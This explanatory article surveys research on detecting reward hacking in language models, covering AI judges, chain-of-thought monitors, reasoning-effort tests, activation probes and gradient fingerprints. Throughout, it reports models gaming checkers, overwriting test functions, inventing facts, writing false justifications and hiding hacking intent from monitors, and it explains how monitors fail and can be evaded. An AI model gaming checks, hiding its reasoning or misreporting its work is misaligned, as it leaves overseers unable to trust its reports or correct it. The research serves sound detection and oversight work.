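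This was an easy test, as EleutherAI acknowledges. Only ten combinations stayed below 10 percent, and eight of them came from models trained on material other than hacks, so the method was mostly distinguishing models that were learning to hack from models that weren't. EleutherAI also trained its models directly on examples instead of using reinforcement learning, so the result may not carry over to a model that discovers hacks by itself. And the method needs a secure checker to recognise each hack, so it can't estimate the rate of a hack that nobody has thought of.

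### AI judges that read the work

An AI judge reads a task and the submitted work, then decides whether the work is a hack. Gabor and colleagues found judges more useful than held-out tests. On the problems with sound tests, a judge based on GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the known hacks. However, people mainly reviewed submissions that some automatic method had flagged, so a hack that every method missed would probably have been counted as honest work.

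Impossible tasks are better for measuring how many cheats a detector misses, because any run that passes must have cheated. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) collected 55 cheats by recent Claude models on impossible competition problems. An AI judge caught all 55 and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, while a set of fixed rules caught only 27 of the cheats. The cheats were simple, since each program only fitted its code to the one altered test. No model passed the self-contradictory version of the problems, where a single special case isn't enough.

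In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, judges caught 86 to 89 percent of cheats on competition problems but only 42 to 65 percent on bugs in larger, real projects. In one missed case, the task was to make a database tool use the new names for two settings instead of the old ones. The altered test passed only if the old name took priority when a user supplied both. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and said it was preserving "backward compatibility". The judge accepted the explanation, although the code did the opposite of what the task required. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

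*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) contains the broadest comparison of judges. It combines eleven public datasets into one benchmark of 92,761 rows and tests six language models as judges on 5,021 open-ended units from six of the datasets. Each unit is a task with one model's response, which is sometimes a long series of actions with software tools. Each judge scored the units from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more counted as a flag.

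| Judge | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Accuracy on multi-turn tool use | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.4% | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 93.1% | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.7% | 9.4% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9% | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.1% | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 75.3% | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

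Grok became unavailable before the researchers could run it on one of the two tool-use datasets. The four strongest of the other judges were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on multi-turn tool use, largely because the share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. The tool-use datasets also differ from the others in length, format and types of hack, so tool use itself may not be the cause. Quan and colleagues left out transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens, all of which came from a tool-use dataset, so the results don't cover the longest agent runs.

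About half of the units in this test are hacks, but hacks may be much rarer in ordinary use. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite imply that it caught about 89 percent of hacks. If 100 of 10,000 outputs were hacks, a judge with the same detection and false-alarm rates would flag about 89 of them along with 218 honest outputs, so about 70 percent of its flags would be false alarms.

A judge tuned on one kind of material may also do badly on another. Quan and colleagues trained a small judge on five datasets and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each dataset had been left out once. Training made the judge better at ranking hacks above honest work on five of the six left-out datasets, but clearly worse on the other. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with a detector for ten kinds of AI failure, including reward hacking. The right score for raising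 a flag varied between benchmarks, so a user would need a few labelled examples from their own setting to set it.

These accuracy figures are limited evidence about disguised hacks. About 85 percent of the RH-Detect units come from datasets that researchers built by prompting models for examples, and these hacks may be more obvious than ones that survive training. The labels come from how each example was made, from fixed rules, or from human and AI reviewers. If a hack fooled the reviewer who labelled it, it would be listed as honest work, and a judge's correct answer would be scored as an error.

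### Which disguised hacks could these methods catch?

Held-out tests and AI judges are most useful against a wrong program that happens to pass its tests. They can expose the leap-year mistake if a held-out test includes a date before 1900 or the judge notices the missing rule. An impossible task or a planted loophole can give a team reason to distrust the model, but neither shows whether this function is wrong.

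If the model copied a correct function from the project's history, the function will pass held-out tests, and a judge that sees only the finished code will find nothing wrong with it. A judge that also sees the model's actions could notice the model opening the old file. A team could plant an answer where the model can find it and measure how often the model copies it, but that rate wouldn't show whether the model copied a particular function.

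None of the four methods is likely to catch a correct program whose unchecked details serve another purpose. A judge might recognise a package with a known security weakness, and the team could then add a test that rejects it. But the judge would probably miss a message hidden in the spacing of the comments.

An impossible task can expose a policy that behaves as intended only on training inputs, if that policy and the intended one happen to behave differently on the task. The task with the mistaken test that gives April 31 days is an example. But the designer has to guess in advance how the two policies might differ.

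## Can the model's written reasoning reveal the hack?

A judge that sees only a finished program can't tell whether the model worked it out or copied it from the project's history. The model's chain of thought might show which it did, for example if it contains "an old commit already has this function, so I'll use that". A *chain-of-thought monitor* is a detector, usually another language model, that reads the reasoning and flags suspicious passages.

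### Why a model might write down its own hack

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. The first is that the model needs the text as working memory on hard tasks. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which pass information up through a fixed stack of layers to produce each word. A result computed near the top can get back to the bottom only as part of the text. A long enough series of steps that each depend on the last therefore has to go through the chain of thought, much as a person doing long division writes down the remainders.

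On easier tasks, the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, but it often writes its plans there anyway. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning when they misbehaved. In the usual way of training, the checker scores only the final answer, so a model loses no reward by writing down a plan that it would never mention in the answer.

Neither reason guarantees that the model will write down the part that reveals the hack. It could write out all the arithmetic it needs and leave out where it got the starting figure.

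### What happened when the monitor's verdict became a penalty

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, March 2025) describes the experiment that started this line of work. A second language model read the reasoning of a model working on coding tasks and flagged attempts to exploit the checker. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, this monitor outperformed monitors that saw only the outcome.

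Baker and colleagues then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so that flagged attempts scored worse. Under strong optimisation pressure, the model kept hacking but stopped showing its intent in its reasoning. As with any detector used in training, hacks that the monitor missed kept their reward. This was worse than a penalty with no effect, because the monitor could no longer detect the hacks.

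### Sound reasoning for a borrowed answer

Written reasoning can also mislead even when training doesn't penalise it. If the answer is already in the prompt, the model can give it without calculating anything. Before the answer, it can write anything that doesn't lower its score, and it has mostly learned to write ordinary-looking working.

*IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes a 2025 Anthropic test of whether models' written reasoning reveals their use of hints. Researchers gave two models hints about exam questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often wrote false arguments for those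 answers.

Leaving out a hint is a less serious fault than inventing an argument. The same article cites Zaman and Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed for not mentioning the hint passed other measures of faithfulness.

In some hacks, almost every line of the reasoning is legitimate. Besides training models on maths problems with a leaked answer, Wang and colleagues trained models with a checker that accepted any negative number. One of these models worked out that some books could be arranged on a shelf in 115,200 ways, then put a minus sign in front of the answer, which is the only evidence of the hack that a monitor could find in the derivation.

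A monitor's success seems to depend on how much reasoning the hack takes. Wang and colleagues varied this by leaking an expression such as 3×3+3 in place of the answer 12. A monitor with 72 billion parameters did badly when the plain answer was leaked, but it caught hacks that took several steps to decode, because the model had to write those steps down. This fits Korbak and colleagues' distinction between reasoning that a model has to write down and reasoning that it only tends to write down.

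### Measuring how much reasoning the answer needed

Wang and colleagues' own detector ignores what the reasoning says. It measures how early in the reasoning the model could already have earned its reward, on the assumption that a hack usually takes less effort than the task. They call the method TRACE, and it works as follows:

1. Record the model's full chain of thought on a task.
2. Cut the text off at several points, for example after 20 percent, 40 percent and so on.
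3. At each cut, tell the model that its reasoning is over and make it answer immediately. For maths problems, collect five such answers.
4. Score these answers with the checker used in training and take the average.
5. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve.
6. Flag the response if the area is larger than the average for the same model before training.

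Suppose two models are asked how many days lie between 3 March 1897 and 9 June 1904. The honest one has to count the years, notice that 1900 had no leap day and add the remaining months to get 2,654. The other has 2,654 in its prompt, labelled as a problem ID. The invented figures below show the average reward at each cut. The last row is for an honest model that only has to count the days from 3 June to 9 June.

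| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question, honest | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Hard question, copied answer | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Easy question, honest | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

The area is measured under straight lines joining the points. For the first row, it is 0.2 × (0/2 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 1/2) = 0.38. If the model averaged 0.45 before training, the test clears the first response, correctly flags the second, and wrongly flags the third.

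The team doesn't need to know what the loophole is, because the flawed checker scores the answers. On problems where the checker accepted any negative number, the hacking models gave negative answers even when their reasoning was cut off early, so they earned the reward before working through the problem.

To compare the test with monitors, Wang and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. The results below are for a model with 3 billion parameters:

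| What the model had trained on | Reasoning-effort test | Chain-of-thought monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, with every answer leaked | Near 1.0 | About 0.7 |
| Code, with every solution leaked | 0.6 | Below 0.1 |
| Maths, with a loophole in only part of the data | Above 0.8 | Lower |

In the coding case, the prompt contained the solution and an instruction to disclose any use of it. The monitor still caught almost nothing, because the model explained the copied code as if it were the model's own design.

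The test can also help find an unknown loophole. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by area and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model identified the leaked problem IDs, but it failed to do so when the researchers grouped the responses by the monitor's verdicts.

These experiments used small models and loopholes that the researchers had planted. Wang and colleagues expect real loopholes to be subtler. Most of the monitors were much larger than the models they checked, so small size probably doesn't explain their poor results. One small coding model evaded both methods by learning to skip the reasoning entirely, which left no text to read or cut.

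### Comparing the early answers with the final one

The reasoning-effort test needs a checker to score every forced answer. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, replace the checker with the model's own final answer. They cut the reasoning every 30 tokens, force five answers at each cut, and find the first cut at which at least four of the five match the final answer. The self-commitment latency is the fraction of the whole reasoning that comes before that cut.

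Shen and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter model 50 school maths problems, both with and without the correct answer as a hint. The median latency was 73 percent without the hint and 3 percent with it. A randomly chosen honest response, written without the hint, would have a longer latency than a randomly chosen response written with it about 88 percent of the time. This figure was 93 percent on the 40 problems that the model got right both ways, so the measure wasn't just picking up wrong answers. A measure of backtracking did no better than chance, although the researchers had expected honest reasoning to show more changes of mind.

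The experiment covers only prompted hacks, since nobody had trained the model to exploit anything. The researchers put the answer in the prompt and left it there when they forced the model to answer early, so the model could settle on that answer immediately by reading the hint. The result shows that the measure can detect when an answer was available from the start, but not how well it would detect a hack that a model had learned in training.

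Detection without the checker also misses some hacks. The model that put a minus sign in front of 115,200 still had to work out that number. Its early answers would be negative and so pass the faulty checker, but they wouldn't match its final answer until the working was nearly finished, so self-commitment latency would probably class the response as honest.

Both methods take a lot of compute. Cutting a 600-token chain of thought every 30 tokens and sampling five answers at each cut means generating about 100 extra answers, so Shen and colleagues suggest the method for audits but not yet for live monitoring. They treat early commitment as a reason to look more closely at a response, not as proof of a hack.

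### Why an honest answer can come early

The easy question in the table produced a false alarm because the model could produce the answer almost as soon as it had read the question. The working that followed explained an answer the model already had, as it also does when the answer is copied. Both methods measure when the answer became available, but they don't show whether it came from a leak or from the model's own ability. Shen and colleagues found that models sometimes committed to an answer early on easy problems, with or without the hint.

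Questions with few possible answers raise the same problem. Wang and colleagues saw models rely less on their reasoning after training on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, probably because they could guess from the options.

Padding makes this problem worse because it increases the area even when the model needs the same amount of reasoning. Suppose a model settles on the right answer after 100 words, and every answer forced before then is wrong. If it stops at 200 words, the area is about 0.5. If training has taught it to keep checking until it reaches 1,000 words, the area is about 0.9. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring how much the area has grown on questions known to contain no loophole and adjusting the threshold to match, but they haven't tested this.

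More questions will be easy for more capable models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can do far more tasks than earlier models with its reasoning switched off, and that tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest the tasks it can do this way are roughly ten times as long. A threshold set on a weaker model would therefore flag much of Astra's honest work.

### Where monitorability stands

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' limited control over their written reasoning as reassuring. A model that can't change its reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words, is less likely to be able to disguise it from a monitor.

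In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was better at controlling its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less monitorable. The evidence for the drop in monitorability comes partly from a suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which OpenAI introduced in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*. In some evaluations, the evaluators change the prompt, and a monitor has to say whether the change affected the answer. In others, the monitor has to determine which method the model used or whether it hacked.

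Most of the fall came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. When its reasoning was as long as Sol's, much of the gap closed. But on one set of coding tasks designed to reveal reward hacking, Astra remained harder to monitor when both models' reasoning was short, partly because it tended to describe its workaround as ordinary reorganising of code, while Sol more openly called it a way round the constraint. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but even when it reasoned at greater length, it gave a rationale that seemed unrelated to the change.

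A monitor that saw only Astra's actions did better than one that saw only Sol's, but this was partly luck. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures as instructed, but Astra happened to hide them more clumsily.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could use unrelated text to hide reasoning it needed, which suggests that, when asked to evade monitors, it succeeds mainly on tasks that take little reasoning. This provides limited reassurance about reward hacking, since copying a leaked answer or adding a minus sign takes almost no reasoning.

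Later reports also suggest that models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute in December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

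Access to the reasoning can make a monitor worse. Exame reports a simulation by the same institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's work. The monitor missed 19 percent of the violations without the full chain of thought and 51 percent with it. OpenAI published neither the number of records nor an explanation. The monitor may have accepted a plausible excuse, as an AI judge did with the "backward compatibility" claim in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. The institute also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. In OpenAI's own evaluations of Astra, however, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, so the simulation may not be typical.

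### Keeping the monitor out of training

Baker and colleagues' result is the main argument for never rewarding or penalising a model according to what a monitor finds in its reasoning. Without that pressure, a model is less likely to learn to disguise its reasoning, so a flag from the monitor remains useful evidence that something in training has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues expect the same problem with their own test. If training penalised early answers, a model might learn hacks that earn the reward only after the full reasoning.

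Leaving the monitor out of training hasn't been enough to preserve monitorability. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant pressure of this kind acted directly on Astra's chain of thought. But Astra's control over its reasoning still grew during reinforcement learning, and this growth correlated with its ability to do tasks without reasoning. OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, link several ordinary parts of development to two abilities that could make a model's written reasoning less revealing. Base models that predicted text better, and some architecture changes, improved performance without reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase models' control over their reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect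 proxies for monitorability, but Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a word. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed less by the effect on Astra than by the prospect that other companies would follow its example and take the technique further, until a model's reasoning steps were completely opaque. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture doesn't explain Astra's increased control over its reasoning.

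Training can also put indirect pressure on the reasoning. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so Korbak and colleagues think that training answers to look good may make the reasoning look good too. Acting on a monitor's flags between training runs also mildly selects for reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company lets misalignment flags from reinforcement learning inform decisions about whether to continue or modify training.

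Korbak and colleagues don't recommend a permanent ban on training the reasoning, because some kinds of supervision might make models safer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose a kind that doesn't use a monitor. They add a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for its *mutual information* with the model's output, meaning how much a reader's uncertainty about the output falls after reading the reasoning. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, including one trained against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three.

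But predicting an answer is easier than explaining where it came from. A reader could predict the model's answer exactly from a false derivation that ends in 2,654, so the derivation could earn this reward in full without mentioning that the model copied the number.

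## Can a detector trained on known hacks read them from the model's internals?

A model that copies 2,654 from its prompt and a model that counts the days can write the same derivation, but they probably compute different things while writing it. If the difference shows up in their activations, a detector could find it without relying on the text. The usual approach is to collect responses already labelled as hacks or honest work, record the model's activations for each one, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.

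### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. At each layer, the network represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, **h**. A linear probe computes

p = σ(**w** · **h** + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results to a constant, b. The function σ turns this sum into a probability. Training sets the weights and b so that labelled hacks get high probabilities and honest work gets low ones. For example, suppose a network has only two activations, and the probe has weights of 1.5 and −1 and b = −1. A response with activations (2, 1) has a sum of 1 and a probability of 0.73, while one with (0.5, 1) has a sum of −1.25 and a probability of 0.22.

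A simpler method sets **w** to the average activations for hacks minus those for honest responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that these "difference-in-means" probes detect reward hacking easily.

A probe's ability to separate its training examples is weak evidence that it can detect hacks. If each example has more activations than there are examples, some set of weights will almost always separate them perfectly, even if the labels are random. To judge a probe, we need to know how well it classifies new responses and how much those responses differ from its training data.

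A single activation often contributes to many unrelated concepts, which makes a probe's weights hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then rebuilds the original activations from those features. Because it uses only a few features at a time, each feature tends to correspond to something a person can recognise. People still have to label the features by inspecting examples, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes.

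### Scoring a response while the model writes it

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, combined sparse autoencoders with linear probes. They made two copies each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families. They trained one copy on a collection of reward hacks and the other on ordinary instructions and answers. Sparse autoencoders turned the activations of the last four layers into features, and linear probes used these features to estimate, at every token, the probability that the hacking copy was writing. The monitor averaged the estimates over tokens and layers and flagged a response if the average was at least 0.5.

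The researchers then tested the monitor on held-out copies whose training data was 5, 10, 50 or 90 percent hacks. Its average score rose with the share of hacks, though less steadily for Qwen. When they compared its flags with GPT-4o's labels for the finished answers, the F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 for copies trained on any hacks. The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's. A monitor like this could in principle stop a response before the model finishes it.

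A weakness of this experiment is that its labels record which copy wrote a response, not whether the response was a hack. Two copies trained on different material may differ in tone, length and layout even when both answer honestly, and a probe can use any of these differences. Agreement with GPT-4o doesn't rule this out, because if 82 percent of a copy's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 score of 0.90.

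### Gradient fingerprints

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* uses a different internal signal, which is how the model's parameters would have to change to make a given response more likely. The hope is that copying an answer and working one out would change the parameters in different directions, even if the two responses read alike. The method works as follows:

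1. Find the five layers whose activations differ most from those of the layer before, and attach a small set of extra parameters to each.
2. Compute the gradient of −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) with respect to these parameters, where x is the prompt and yₜ is the response's t-th token. The gradient shows which small changes would raise the response's probability fastest.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a fixed random matrix and scale it to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
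4. Sort the fingerprints of many responses into two clusters.
5. Have a strong language model read the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and decide which cluster contains the hacks.
6. Score each response by how much closer its fingerprint is to the centre of the hacking cluster than to the other centre.

The method therefore needs only 32 labelled responses at each checkpoint. On code with leaked solutions and on multiple-choice logic questions, its F1 score was about 0.8. The reasoning-effort test scored about 0.6 on both, and a chain-of-thought monitor scored about 0.1 on code and 0.4 on logic. On maths problems with leaked answers, the researchers also tried clustering the activations themselves and training a linear probe on them:

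| Training step | Gradient fingerprints | Clusters of activations | Linear probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

By step 20, more than 90 percent of the responses were hacks. The clustering method tends to form groups of similar size, so it no longer separated the hacks from the few honest responses. Fingerprints are therefore useful while hacking is spreading, but not once nearly all responses are hacks.

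The researchers' conclusion from the last column, that a linear classifier can't detect these hacks, seems too strong. The boundary between two cluster centres is linear, so the middle column shows that some linear rule on the activations did better than the trained probe. More likely, what the probe learned from its training examples didn't carry over to the test responses, whereas the clusters were fitted afresh.

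The labelling step can also miss disguised hacks. In the coding experiment, the language model judged 94 to 100 percent of its sample from the "honest" cluster to be honest. But when the researchers replaced the leaked solutions with wrong ones to see which responses had depended on them, they found that only 55 to 59 percent of the cluster was honest. It was still the more honest cluster, since only about 9 percent of the other one was honest.

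Even an imperfect detector like this can help clean up training data. The researchers stopped training before hacking took over, sampled responses with correct answers, and fine-tuned the model on those that the fingerprints classed as honest. True accuracy in maths rose from 30.5 to 37.1 percent. Selecting responses with the reasoning-effort test gave 35.0 percent, and selecting them at random gave 32.0 percent. A model trained on problems without leaks reached 48.4 percent. On code, selecting by fingerprint raised true accuracy from 19.6 to 23.3 percent, while the other two methods lowered it.

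### Putting a probe's verdict into the reward

*Steering RL Training* benchmarks ways to prevent reward hacking during reinforcement learning. A small model, Qwen3-4B, solves programming problems and earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. The prompt says that a function called "run_tests()" will evaluate the solution. If the model's answer defines a function with that name, the new function overwrites the real one. Before training, the model almost never did this to cheat, but it discovered the trick within about 80 to 100 training steps. By the end of training, it hacked 79 percent of the time.

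The benchmark's probe was trained on the base model's activations for labelled solutions to other problems. The solutions covered three loopholes and several function names, so that the probe couldn't rely on the name "run_tests". Before reinforcement learning, the probe ranked a hack above an honest solution 99 percent of the time. A *penalty* subtracted 3 points from responses the probe flagged, while *screening* instead left them out of the training update.

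With the penalty, none of three runs learned to hack, although the probe's accuracy during training was only about 80 percent. With screening, one run in three did. The penalty also failed in one of three runs with a simulated monitor that was right 90 percent of the time, and the benchmark's arithmetic shows how. A hack that the monitor missed earned 3.5 points and one that it caught earned 0.5, so hacks averaged

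0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points

An honest attempt that failed the tests earned only 0.5. Training therefore favoured hacking over honest failure, even though the monitor caught nine hacks in ten. A 4-point penalty would have lowered the average reward for hacks to −0.1, but it would also have punished wrongly flagged honest work more heavily.

In *hacktrace*, the size of the penalty mattered in the same way. Without a penalty, 82 to 91 percent of the model's passing solutions were cheats. A penalty based on an activation probe cut that share to between 1 and 5 percent when the maximum penalty was at least twice the reward for passing. When the maximum was half the reward, 81 percent were still cheats.

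In the benchmark runs where the model still hacked, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training, but it changed little in the other runs. In the run where the model hacked despite screening by the probe, accuracy began high and then dropped sharply. Eventually the probe was screening out more than half the responses, and most of those left for the model to learn from were hacks the probe had missed. The model hacked in too few runs to establish whether it had learned to evade the monitors, but optimising a model against a detector can degrade that detector.

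A follow-up by the same lead author, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), reports less favourable results. The researchers ran each experiment ten times. They trained the main probe on other datasets, as a team would have to if it didn't yet know the loophole, and most runs with a penalty still ended in hacking. A probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs in the same environment prevented hacking when they repeated those runs, and suppressed it in seven new ones.

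Accuracy measured before training did not reliably predict how well a monitor worked. Simulated monitors that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time, and whose errors were random, did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. This is consistent with random errors being less harmful than structured ones.

The way a team applies the probe also matters. In another of the follow-up's environments, the model answered medical questions and earned part of its reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Penalising answers that the first probe flagged did not change how often the model agreed. Wong and colleagues then made the probe quicker to flag, replaced some hard questions with easier ones, and screened flagged answers instead of penalising them. The model's rate of agreeing with wrong diagnoses fell by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained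 without the loophole.

### Translating activations into English

A probe outputs a number without an explanation. A *natural language autoencoder* is meant to describe in English what the activations represent. It consists of two language models. The first receives the activations in place of an input word and writes the description. The second turns the description back into activations. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that let the second closely reconstruct the original activations.

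This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, since a private code would work just as well. But *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence that they can contain knowledge a model doesn't state. Qwen3-8B had to judge, for example, a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. It was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text, for almost all of 32 ways of asking.

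Researchers tested the technique on reward hacking by applying it to the monitor instead of the model doing the work. The monitors were open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, which read records of stronger AI agents' actions and judged whether each agent had hacked. The researchers trained a simple word-counting classifier on descriptions of the monitors' activations to see whether it could detect hacks better than the monitors' stated verdicts.

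The researchers first took descriptions at eight evenly spaced points in each record, and the classifier beat the stated verdict on only one of three collections. Most of the descriptions were about the format of the nearby text, such as command-line output, and could be nearly identical for a hack and an honest solution. The researchers then asked the monitor directly whether the agent had hacked, and took a description at the moment it answered. These descriptions beat the stated verdict on most of the records, including some with the agent's incriminating remarks removed. The monitor's internals apparently contained evidence of hacks that was missing from its stated verdict.

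When the monitor wrote out its ordinary chain of thought, a classifier trained on that text usually recovered more of the missed hacks than one trained on the monitor's descriptions, although the latter caught a few that the former didn't. A probe on the monitor's activations did best overall. All of these methods depended on what the monitor had understood from the record, so they couldn't reveal a copied answer if nothing in the record pointed to copying. Detecting such copying would require activations from the agent itself.

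### What has the probe learned to recognise?

A probe can use anything that differs between the labelled hacks and the labelled honest work. If models cheat mainly on hard problems, it can do well by recognising hard problems. *hacktrace* rules this out by comparing Qwen3-8B's attempts at the same programming problem. On 239 problems left out of the probe's training, the probe ranked a cheating attempt above an honest one 98.7 percent of the time.

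However, a classifier with no access to activations did almost as well, at 98.5 percent, using 22 simple features of the finished code and tests. In one version of the task, the model could edit the tests and did so in 98 percent of its cheats, which anyone could detect by comparing the files. The activations had a clearer advantage when the tests were read-only (99.7 percent compared with 97.3). Most of this result therefore concerns open hacks, and it doesn't show that a probe can find hacks that leave no trace in the output.

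Some detectors depend heavily on wording. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a probe on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a separate model computes to summarise a text. Given full records of an agent's work, the probe caught 83 percent of hacks at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest work. When the researchers kept only the agent's commands and the computer's output, it caught 9 percent. The probe didn't use the agent's own activations, but activations also reflect the words the agent has just written.

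A detector's accuracy also depends on whether its training labels count failed attempts to cheat as hacks. If they count only successful ones, and a model deletes one failing test but still fails another, its attempt is labelled honest. In the version of the *hacktrace* task with editable tests, detectors trained on such labels ranked cheating attempts above honest ones only 13 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most of them had learned to treat a typical attempt to cheat as a sign of honesty.

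Even with better labels, a probe may recognise an action without recognising that it violates anyone's intent. The instructions in *hacktrace* told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". When the tests were read-only, they explicitly allowed it to print the expected answers, so a model that did so was following its instructions. The probe could learn to recognise hard-coding from these examples, but not to recognise when a model represents its own action as something the user wouldn't want.

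Some evidence suggests a more general signal. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* identified directions in a model's activations from its coding work, then limited how far the activations could move along them. This also reduced hacking on tasks in ordinary language. The directions therefore affect more than code, though they could represent something broader than exploitation, such as carelessness. Reducing hacking this way also doesn't show that the directions can be used to detect it.

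New kinds of hack remain difficult to detect. In a third environment, Wong and colleagues rewarded a model for writing biographies with many facts, and it learned to invent facts. Their probe caught 68 percent of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30 percent of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. Lowering the probe's threshold and making other improvements reduced the hacking rate by only 9 percentage points.

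If a disguised hack fools whoever labels the training examples, the probe learns to accept others like it, and more data labelled the same way won't fix this. A model that wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year may also have no internal sign of cheating for a probe to find. Copying a leaked answer is a better target because the model has to use the leak, but the probe still needs correctly labelled examples of copying. Some detectors avoid needing labelled hacks by learning only from trusted examples and flagging responses that the model produced in a different way.

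## Can a monitor notice that a familiar output has an unfamiliar cause?

A team with no labelled examples of disguised hacks may still have plenty of examples of work it trusts. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed using such examples to define what is normal. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* means flagging an output that the model produced for a different internal reason than it did on the trusted examples, even if the output looks ordinary.

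### The normal reason

In the SmartVault thought experiment, an AI predicts what a camera pointed at a diamond will show. The team collects cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there, then looks for an explanation of why the AI predicts it will appear. The explanation might be that light reflects off the diamond, whose atoms stay in place from one frame to the next. For each new case, the team tests whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.

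Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The predicted video looks the same, but now because the robber made an object that reflects light in the same way. The original explanation no longer accounts for the video, so the team rejects the plan. It would fail even for a copy that matched the diamond atom for atom. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, but here a huge disturbance happened to put identical atoms back. Christiano suspects that nobody could steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason. If the normal reason still held, it would seem fair to say that nothing had been stolen.

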